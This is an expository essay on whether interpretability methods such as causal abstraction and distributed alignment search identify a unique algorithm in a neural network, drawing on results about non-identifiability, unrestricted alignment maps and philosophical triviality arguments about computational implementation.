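We can remove any set of hidden units by fixing them at zero, which gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them still compute XOR. The two smallest are $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$, which share no units. The first detects each of the two mixed inputs, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count when there are two.

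Choosing $\{h_1, h_2\}$ as the circuit still leaves several interpretations of what it computes. If 1 means true, $h_1$ is "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" and $h_2$ is "$x_2$ and not $x_1$". If 0 means true, $h_1$ is instead "$x_1$ implies $x_2$". We can make this choice separately for each unit. The output gate could also be either OR or XOR, because the two units are never both 1 on an ordinary input. Two choices for each unit and two for the gate make eight interpretations, all correct on every input.

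Now suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the network's only hidden units. An algorithm with two intermediate variables, $P$ ($x_1$ and not $x_2$) and $Q$ ($x_2$ and not $x_1$), aligns perfectly with $h_1$ and $h_2$. Another algorithm, which has a single intermediate variable $R$ ("the inputs differ") and copies it to the output, aligns perfectly with the direction $h_1 + h_2$. If the network had another layer that passed this sum along, $R$ would align with that layer too. The same happens in a transformer whenever the residual stream carries a value unchanged through several layers.

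### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions like this one. At that size they could list every candidate explanation and check each one, so they didn't have to rely on a search that stops at the first success. In a network trained on XOR they found:

- 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour;
- an average of 535.8 interpretations for each circuit;
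- 159 mappings between algorithm and network that passed the alignment test.

The first two figures together give about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation for a function with four possible inputs. The team also varied the network's size, the number of tasks it learned, the training loss and the noise, and studied a network trained on images of handwritten digits. They describe the non-identifiability as systematic.

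These counts may include the same explanation more than once, since two interpretations can differ only in whether 0 or 1 means true. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. By that standard, renaming true and false makes no difference, but an OR gate and an XOR gate remain distinct because some networks implement one and not the other. A count of inequivalent interpretations could be well below 535.8, but the OR and XOR readings of the small circuit show that it can still be more than one.

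Nobody can make such a list for a language model. The different circuits found for one task in Llama-3.2-1B look like the same phenomenon, but each disagreed with the model on some prompts, so they may be different errors rather than correct alternatives. The Boolean networks are useful because every explanation on the list passes exactly.

#### Stricter criteria

If uniqueness matters, the obvious remedy is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues discuss such criteria but don't count how many explanations would meet them. We can count them for the four-unit network.

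Suppose an explanation must also predict what happens when we remove any single unit. The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ predicts that without $h_1$ the network will get (1, 0) wrong. But the network still gets it right, because $h_3$ is also active. Each of the five circuits that omit at least one unit makes at least one such false prediction, so only the full set of four units meets the requirement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a similar case, in which adding interventions on single components restores identifiability.

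Interventions also rule out four of the eight interpretations of $\{h_1, h_2\}$. If we take $h_1$ from the input (1, 0) and $h_2$ from (0, 1), both units are 1 and the circuit outputs 1, so the gate is OR, not XOR. The remaining four interpretations differ only in which value of each unit counts as true.

Behaviour alone is consistent with many explanations, and interventions rule out some of them. In this example, the surviving circuit is the entire hidden layer, so it does not simplify the network. The result also depends on fixing the units in advance. We removed and swapped $h_1$ to $h_4$ themselves, whereas DAS can choose new coordinates. Once researchers can choose the coordinates freely, more interventions no longer help to narrow down the explanations.

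### With a free choice of map, any algorithm fits

The formal theory lets an alignment map be any invertible function, while DAS in its usual form allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The abstraction is exact for all interchange interventions, including those with several sources and those nested inside one another.

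The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, since every prompt is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, and for digital images. It fails for inputs that can be any real number.
2. Every layer is injective: two different inputs never produce the same activations. The paper proves that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. Training or rounding could in principle break it.
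3. Every layer is strictly output-surjective: for each possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes it the clear winner. Language models may violate this, because their last layer can be too narrow to make every token the most probable one, but earlier tests suggest that this is rare in practice.
4. The network is large enough. There must be a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order of layers that matches the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
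5. The network solves the task, with the right answer on every input. If we change nothing, the network and the algorithm must already agree.

None of these is about how the network computes its answer. A large language model that performs a task without error comes close to meeting all five.

#### The proof on four inputs

The following example, with four possible inputs, is not in their paper but follows the construction in its appendix. The network copies two bits into two hidden neurons, $a = x_1$ and $b = x_2$, and outputs 1 if $a + b$ exceeds 1.5, so it computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$. We will align it with a roundabout algorithm for the same task, which first computes $V = x_1$ XOR $x_2$ and then returns "$x_1$ and not $V$".

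We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The alignment map sends the activations for input $n$ to the new coordinates $(n, n)$. We assign the first coordinate to $V$, reading 2 and 3 as true and 1 and 4 as false, and leave the second unassigned. $V$ then has the right value on ordinary runs.

A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the result is (1, 3). No input produces these coordinates, because every input produces two equal coordinates. The map has to turn (1, 3) back into values for the two neurons, but nothing so far determines which values, so we can pick any unused pair that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

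| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's output | Neuron values we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 | (4, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | (−3, 0) |

When the base is (0, 0) or (0, 1), $x_1$ is 0, so the algorithm outputs 0 whatever $V$ is. The six swaps that pair one of these bases with a different source can go to (−4, 0), (−5, 0) and so on. In the four remaining cases, the base and source are the same input, so nothing changes. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 combinations, so IIA is 100%.

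Yet the XOR algorithm is in the map, and nothing in the network computes XOR. After a swap, the two coordinates record which inputs served as source and base, and the map uses that information to look up an answer.

The general proof takes the same steps. It gives every natural activation new coordinates so that any single coordinate identifies the activation. This is possible because there are only countably many natural activations and uncountably many real numbers. Swaps produce only countably many new combinations. For each possible output, the activations that produce it include a small ball around the one that assumption 3 provides, and a ball contains uncountably many points. Each combination can therefore be mapped to an unused activation with the right output. A final step extends the map to the rest of the space so that it is invertible everywhere.

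If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof builds a map for each layer in turn. The spare coordinate in each layer records all earlier variables, including any that an intervention has changed. This works only if later layers keep different activations distinct, whether they are natural or patched.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and every input. They therefore tested which maps gradient descent finds in practice.

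### Perfect scores from untrained models

They compared three kinds of map. For the first, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to assign to each variable. The second was the usual DAS map, a rotation or reflection. The third was a reversible neural network, a non-linear map that can be run backwards exactly. They could make this map more powerful by adding layers or widening it.

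#### Hierarchical equality

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that answered over 99% of test examples correctly. Linear maps reproduced the original DAS pattern, in which IIA for the two equality relations dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally conclude that the network computes the relations early and discards them by layer 3. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the relations were located.

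They then aligned the algorithm with networks whose weights were still random. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. As training progressed, simpler maps also reached high scores.

All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed around 50%. This apparent conflict with the theorem prompted a check of its assumptions. Injectivity appeared to hold, since 1,280,000 random inputs produced no two identical activations. The limit seems to lie in the map, which could memorise a small set of examples but not a large one. When trained on 1,000 examples, it exceeded an IIA of 0.99 on those examples. When trained on 1,280,000, it never exceeded 0.55, even on the examples it was trained on.

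Distances between activations suggest why. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs with different values were about 0.015 apart. The network keeps the identity of the first object, but in differences too small for a map of this size to use reliably. A low score with a non-linear map can result from the map's limited capacity, so it doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong.

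#### Indirect object identification

The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It uses that order to select which of the two names to output.

After training, only the 160M and 410M models could do the task. But with a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, which have random weights and can't do the task. The two small trained models, which also fail at it, had lower alignment scores than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' activations may concentrate in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the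 map to extract.

They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's accuracy.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task and they do not. The four-input example suggests why they can still score 100%. A swap between two different sentences produces a combination of coordinates, and the map determines what that combination means. The model's own wrong answers appear only if the swap changes nothing, as when a sentence is its own source, and random pairs of sentences would almost never include that case. A network that fails the task can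 therefore have an IIA of 100%, even though the full definition of abstraction rules out such a network. Reporting the network's accuracy without any intervention next to its IIA would reveal the failure.

The scores came from sentences held out of training, so the map had learned more than a list of examples. But IIA was low when the test sentences also used names absent from training. What the map had learned was tied to particular names, although the variable it was supposed to find, the order of the names, does not depend on which names are used.

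### What could narrow the choice

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they learn nothing from finding an alignment. Any solution must add an assumption about how networks encode information, and different solutions add different assumptions.

#### Linear maps

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the alignment in the four-input example. In a swap from (0, 0) into (1, 0) and a swap from (0, 1) into (1, 1), the source differs from the base by the same amount, (−1, 0). The change a linear swap makes depends only on that difference, so $a + b$ must change by the same amount in both cases. To match the algorithm, however, the first swap must raise $a + b$ from 1 to above 1.5, and the second must lower it from 2 to 1.5 or less.

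The constraint is justified only if the variable has a linear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences developed layered "onion" representations that are clearly non-linear. It also states that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several linear dimensions. This evidence makes linearity a reasonable default for language models, but researchers have searched mostly with linear methods, which would miss non-linear representations.

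Linear maps can also be too permissive, as parasite features show. Neuroscientists often use linear regression to relate brain activity to a computational model, and they have the same disagreement over whether arbitrary linear mappings are too permissive or too restrictive.

Comparing maps has not settled which explanation is right. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's IIA rose as the model learned the task, while the eight-layer map's IIA was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours linear encoding but say they can't turn that intuition into an argument. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task by itself.

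#### Simple maps

Researchers could prefer the simplest map that works instead of forbidding non-linear maps. This assumes that a network's later layers read a variable in a simple way, so the more a map computes, the more likely it is to be doing computation that is then credited to the network. The training curves fit this idea, since the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as the networks learned.

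The same debate took place earlier over probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a task from activations that merely preserve the input. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and penalising it for the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues observe that none of these remedies resolved the debate.

One difficulty is weighing accuracy against the simplicity of the map. Suppose one algorithm reaches an IIA of 90% with a rotation and another reaches 100% with an eight-layer map. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Another difficulty is that a map's complexity depends on the available operations. The change to polar coordinates takes one line to write down, but a reversible network might need many layers to approximate it.

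#### Maps that generalise

The map in the four-input example makes no prediction about a fifth input. This suggests a third requirement, that an alignment learned on some inputs must work on others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can do this, so the requirement excludes the kind of lookup table its proof relies on.

How much a test on new inputs excludes depends on how different those inputs are. Untrained Pythia models passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. The alignments that Wu and colleagues found in a random network of Alpaca's size failed completely on a new price range.

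This assumes that the network encodes the variable in the same way on both sets of inputs. That is plausible for the order of two names, which is the same relation for every pair. It is less safe elsewhere, because a network may use one mechanism for common cases and another for rare ones. An alignment that is correct for the common cases would then fail on the rare ones. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which inputs the hypothesis covers, or they can dismiss any failure as outside its scope.

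#### Random networks as a control

Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, as the developers of DAS did. In the Pythia experiments, this control rules out the eight-layer map, which scores as well before training as after it.

This comparison assumes that a random network is as easy to fit as a trained one, but the small Pythia models scored lower when trained than when untrained, so subtracting the control would give a negative result. In other cases the bias could go the other way, because a search might build parasite features from directions that exist only in the trained network. A high score on a random network is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, but a low score doesn't prove that the alignment in the trained network is real.

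These requirements can be combined. A linear alignment that transfers to new names and fails on a random network has passed three tests with different weaknesses. Transfer is probably the hardest to pass by accident if the researcher chooses the new inputs beforehand. But each test still requires an assumption. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly. For activation patching, it lists the assumptions that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate dormant circuits, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. For causal abstraction, it lists the assumption that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under intervention.

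### Several explanations can be true together

Non-uniqueness is not always a problem. In the network with only $h_1$ and $h_2$, one algorithm uses the variables $P$ and $Q$, and the other uses $R$ ("the inputs differ"). Both are exact abstractions, and they are compatible because $R$ is true whenever $P$ or $Q$ is. Merging the first algorithm's variables gives the second. The more and less detailed descriptions of bubble sort are compatible in the same way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations at different levels of abstraction can coexist.

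A coarser description can remove a tie between explanations. In the four-unit network, the circuits $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$ are rival explanations of the same output. We no longer have to choose between them if we treat the whole hidden layer as one variable that records whether the inputs differ. Swapping the entire layer between two inputs always transfers that variable correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes causal abstraction's ability to absorb overdetermination into a coarser variable as promising, but adds that the measures in current use are still non-identifiable in practice.

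This reply covers only compatible explanations. We can check compatibility by comparing what the explanations predict for the same intervention. The OR and XOR readings of the output gate predict different outputs when both units are 1, so at most one is right. Many of the 85 circuits may also conflict in this way, as the six circuits in the four-unit network do when we remove one unit.

The algorithms that fit only through an unrestricted map are harder to classify. In the AND network, the neurons hold the two input bits under one alignment and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ under another. The two alignments never give conflicting predictions about the same change to the neurons, because "set $V$ to false" means a different change under each map. A pluralist who asks only for consistency would therefore have to accept both and, by the theorem, every other algorithm for the task.

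How much non-identifiability matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a pragmatic researcher may need only an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. For that purpose, two explanations that make the same predictions about every planned intervention are equally good. But the XOR alignment fails even this standard, because it predicts nothing until someone has worked out, for each pair of inputs, what the algorithm should output and which activations would produce it.

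## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Philosophers encountered the problem of unrestricted mappings before interpretability researchers did, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. A rock passes through a series of states, as does a running program, so the states of one can be paired with the states of the other. If such a pairing were enough for the rock to run the program, every physical object would run every program.

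### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam presented this conclusion as a theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Giunti's *What is a physical realization* (2017) quotes it as "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each one.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. It takes any object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Outside radiation keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let $s_1$ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, and so on up to $s_7$. Putnam then defines two larger states:

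$$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6$$

The rock goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$, as the automaton requires. Grouping the rock's states differently would fit the rock to a different automaton.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He thinks a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that mentions causal relations among program states, could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. On his view, computation therefore depends on an observer, unlike a heart's pumping of blood.

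### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replies that a rule such as "A leads to B" covers what would happen as well as what did happen. Putnam's grouping describes only a single run. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state in neither group. If the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, but never enters C during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

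Putnam's construction therefore reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Ordinary runs of a neural network also show only traces, so experimenters intervene to find out what the network would do in states those runs don't reach.

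Requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't exclude much by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we let the clock's successive states stand for an automaton's states A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we let them stand for C, D and whatever follows. The object then reliably follows all of the automaton's transition rules, including those that a given run never uses. Any object with a clock and a dial thus implements every automaton that takes no input.

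Adding inputs excludes fewer systems than one might expect. Suppose one automaton outputs 0 whatever its input, and another computes whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A physical system that implements the first also implements the second if it has a dial and records its inputs. Each input history leaves the system in a different physical state, so we can label that state with the one the prime tester would be in after the same inputs.

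Sutter and colleagues prove a closely related theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. They assume that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network's input can be determined from the activations of any layer.

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component has its own physical region and every combination of component values leads to the right next state. Labelling whole histories no longer works, because the system must also make the right transition when we combine one region's state from one history with another region's state from a second.

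A system could still trivially satisfy Chalmers's definition by copying the state of every region into every region at each step. With three components, each step would triple the system's size, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could satisfy the definition this way. He concedes that an impossibly large one would, and he counts that as a flaw in the definition.

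Interchange interventions apply this recombination test to a network by combining one part's state on one input with the other parts' states on another. Constructive abstraction also resembles Chalmers's definition in requiring separate parts of the network for separate variables. Alignment maps remove that requirement. Chalmers warned that if each component's value may be determined by an arbitrary mapping from the whole system's state, his definition reduces to the weaker one, which a record of the input can satisfy.

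The theorem also avoids the explosion in size, because a single exact real number can encode an entire input. Networks in practice have limited precision. A coordinate stored as a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so it can distinguish at most that many inputs.

### Implementation under a translation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a definition of implementation that allows such maps. They treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which identifies what makes a difference to a system's behaviour and what would happen if something changed. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, meaning the kind of re-description that an alignment map produces. The definition is relative to a class of permitted translations,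 such as only rotations or all invertible functions.

One of their examples shows how much depends on that class. The algorithm for hierarchical equality checks whether the first pair of shapes matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and outputs 1 if the two results agree. A second circuit also checks whether the first pair matches ($D_1$), but it computes the final answer directly from all four shapes ($D_2$) and outputs that, so $D_1$ has no effect on the output.

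We can still translate this circuit into the algorithm by defining $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The table, which is not in their paper, uses a base input where only the first pair matches and a source input where only the second pair matches.

| Run of the second circuit | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
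| Base with $D_1$ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the algorithm, the same swap of $B_1$ leaves both comparisons at 0, so they agree and the output is 1. The last row matches this because keeping $B_2$ at 0 forces $D_2$ to differ from the new $D_1$. An ordinary patch of $D_1$ changes nothing, yet the circuit implements the algorithm if this translation is permitted. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that some people might feel strongly that the circuit does not implement it. They attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations, which they treat as separate from the definition of implementation.

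#### What the parts represent

Explanations of this kind usually claim that some part of the system represents something, for example that the two faces match. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for such claims. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. $B_2$ meets all three in the algorithm because it tracks whether the second pair matches, the output depends on it, and forcing it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that whatever implements $B_2$ in a network therefore represents the same thing.

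The condition about use is harder to apply under a translation. The second circuit answers correctly without using $D_1$, and a parasite feature carries information about a subject's gender that the model doesn't normally use to choose the verb. In both cases, the output follows the variable only when an experimenter intervenes through a particular map. If "use" means use in ordinary runs, neither case qualifies. In their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

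Another difficulty is that we can say a network misrepresents something only if we prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits the network better. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no error.

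Sun and Toneva object that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to reason about. Approximate abstraction gives a score instead, but we can't tell from the score whether a mismatch is a mistake by the network or a flaw in the description.

### The triviality argument for networks

The theorem about unrestricted maps turns Putnam's argument into one about trained networks:

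1. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under a permitted translation.
2. Every invertible translation is permitted.
3. If a network solves a task and meets the theorem's other assumptions, such a translation exists for every algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network.
4. So the network implements all of those algorithms.
5. Saying that a network implements a particular algorithm should tell us more than that the network solves the task.
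6. So the definition in premise 1, with every translation permitted, doesn't capture what such a claim should tell us.

Putnam similarly concluded that if any system with the right inputs and outputs has every functional organisation that would produce them, then a theory that identifies mental states with functional organisation amounts to behaviourism.

The required translations are not always too complicated to find, so we can't rely on that difficulty to prevent trivial alignments. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the translations even with multi-layer reversible networks. That was true of one algorithm for hierarchical equality, but on indirect object identification the same kind of map perfectly aligned an algorithm with untrained models.

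#### Restricting the translations

Rejecting premise 2 blocks the argument, but it is hard to say which translations to keep. Requiring a separate physical region for each variable, as Chalmers does, would be too strict for trained networks. Distributed alignment search found the equality relations only after rotating the activations, so this requirement would rule out one of the theory's best results. Chalmers himself thought the requirement might be too strong even for ordinary computers, where virtual memory can store a variable in different places at different times.

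Allowing only linear translations of $D_1$ and $D_2$ excludes the second circuit above. When $D_2$ is the same in both runs, changing $D_1$ from 1 to 0 must raise the output if $D_2$ is 0 and lower it if $D_2$ is 1. A linear swap makes the same change in both cases, so it can't do both. But parasite features still pass with linear maps, and in some conditions with rotations. So under a linear restriction the general theorem no longer applies, but an alignment isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

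Another suggestion is to allow only "natural" states. Chalmers declined to use this objection against Putnam because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends a semantic restriction, on which laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, which rocks and hurricanes lack. This excludes the rock, but it helps less in choosing between two algorithms for a language model, because each comes with its own account of what the activations represent. If content depends on causal role, we would need to know the algorithm before we could use the content to identify it.

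#### How coarse a variable should be

Two ideas from the philosophy of causation partly guide the choice of variables. On James Woodward's interventionist account, which Geiger, Harding and Icard broadly adopt, a good causal variable is one that would change the effect if manipulated. Under Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, a cause should also contain just enough detail to account for the effect. Yablo's pigeon pecks at anything red, so "crimson" is too specific a cause of its pecking, and "coloured" would be too broad because the pigeon ignores blue.

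In the three-bit AND network, $h_1$ holds the exact number of ones among the first two bits, which is likewise too specific. "At least one" is too broad, because it groups 1 with 2, and these have different effects when the third bit is 1. "Both are ones" is proportional. The one-bit model of the maximum network fails by the same principle, because its variable groups hidden states that have different effects.

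Proportionality depends on the alternatives considered. If a pigeon had seen only crimson and green targets, we could not tell from its behaviour whether "crimson" or "red" was the better description. A narrow set of test inputs creates the same ambiguity for a network.

Neither idea determines which coordinates to use. In the earlier alignment of an AND network with an algorithm that computes XOR, setting the XOR variable controls the output exactly as it does in the algorithm. The variable is also proportional, since its two values have different effects and it makes no finer distinctions. An interventionist who asks only for control has no reason to reject it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence and say that restricting the class of translations would need further justification.

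#### Requiring a gain in explanation or prediction

They respond by accepting that a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, and they ask for more from an explanation. They think abstraction under any translation is a suitable minimal definition of implementation, so they accept that a claim of implementation can be true without being informative. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. But people usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs, how further training will change it, and how it will handle a task that nobody has fully specified.

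Suppose a child learns hierarchical equality with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, we would expect the child to succeed when up or down arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, whatever implements $B_2$ represents sameness only within a limited domain.

This test doesn't distinguish the algorithm from the circuit with the idle $D_1$, because either mechanism will give the right answer if the child treats up and down as the old input values for smiling and frowning. The two differ when learning changes one step. Suppose the first pair now counts as matching when its colours match. A system built like the algorithm only has to change its first comparison, but the other circuit has to change $D_2$, because changing $D_1$ alone would have no effect. This is an example of the second kind of question on their list,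 about the effects of further training.

An alignment must do more than predict ordinary outputs correctly, since all algorithms for a task predict the same outputs wherever the network is right. It could, for example, predict the effects of retraining or still work on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) that used variables located with linear maps to predict how models would handle variants of a task. In the price-comparison task, for instance, the prices could be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they correctly matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

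This is a better standard than a high score on familiar inputs, and a lookup table fails it. It also makes explanation a matter of degree, which depends on the test. For example, a researcher who tested new sentences but no new names would have concluded that the maps fitted to untrained Pythia models improved prediction.

#### Choosing a level and a purpose

Chalmers accepts a weak version of the view that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a level of description and a purpose. He agrees that most physical systems implement several automata, and that which one we mention depends on our interests. But he holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is still an objective question, and that almost no systems implement a given complex automaton.

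Once we have fixed the permitted translations, the inputs and the interventions, the algorithm either is or isn't an abstraction of the network, though researchers may be able to test only a sample of cases. This answers part of Searle's objection, because our choices determine which question we ask but not its answer. Searle could still say that the activations count as "true" or "first pair matches" only because someone reads them that way. Interpretability researchers can accept this, because they start with inputs and outputs that already have a meaning and want to know which internal changes connect them.

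If researchers can choose any translation and purpose after seeing the results, they can always find a level at which their favoured algorithm fits. Treating implementation as relative to a purpose therefore works only if they also state in advance which translations are allowed. They can then use the demand for prediction to check whether that restriction was a good one.

### What a published claim should state

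Lin and Liu argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims about networks should disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the claim. They distinguish these assumptions from validation metrics such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, which measure the effect of an intervention. The assumptions are needed to explain why that effect supports one particular mechanism.

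For activation patching, they list a complete circuit, no dormant pathways and an adequate metric. For causal abstraction, they list optimisation validity, meaning that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical artefacts, and a correspondence that holds under intervention.

Backup heads, illusory subspaces and the choice between probability and logit difference show that each of the three patching assumptions can fail. The perfect scores on untrained networks show that optimisation validity can also fail. The list of assumptions for causal abstraction omits the class of permitted maps, although the triviality argument depends on it.

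To find out whether papers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu chose ten from several areas of interpretability, including circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. They deliberately included early influential papers and more recent ones. A single coder judged each paper on four points:

| What the coder looked for | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 8 implicitly causal, 2 explicitly causal; none named a basis for identification |
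| Identification assumptions in the main text | No dedicated section; 6 discussed them in part, 4 not at all |
| A test that could falsify the claim | None had a full test; 3 had a partial one |
| A validation metric in place of identification assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The coder recorded no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification, but the paper defined completeness, searched for sets of heads that would violate it, and reported finding some. The coder also recorded no test for Wu and colleagues' study of Alpaca, which repeated its search on a randomly initialised model and tested its alignments on new price ranges. Neither paper gave a numbered list of its assumptions, but both reported experiments that could have counted against their claims.

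A sample chosen this way can show that prominent papers in several areas lack a dedicated section on assumptions, but not how common the omission is across the field, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They also had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and other basic details. They report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but nobody can establish that from an abstract. The coders agreed on the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that substituted a metric for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

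Lin and Liu's case for disclosure doesn't depend on how many papers omit their assumptions, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions regardless. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, what identifies the effect. They want the main text to list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They acknowledge the worry that such sections could become boilerplate.

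A claim that a network implements an algorithm must include the choices that make it definite. "Alpaca checks a price against both bounds" omits most of them. A fuller version would specify that Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations, which layers and token positions they searched, and which price ranges and prompts they covered. It would report the interchange intervention accuracy, the score for a random rotation, and the three other algorithms they tried. It would also include a result that would count against the claim, such as an alignment learned on dollar prices failing when the same model correctly compares prices in lira.
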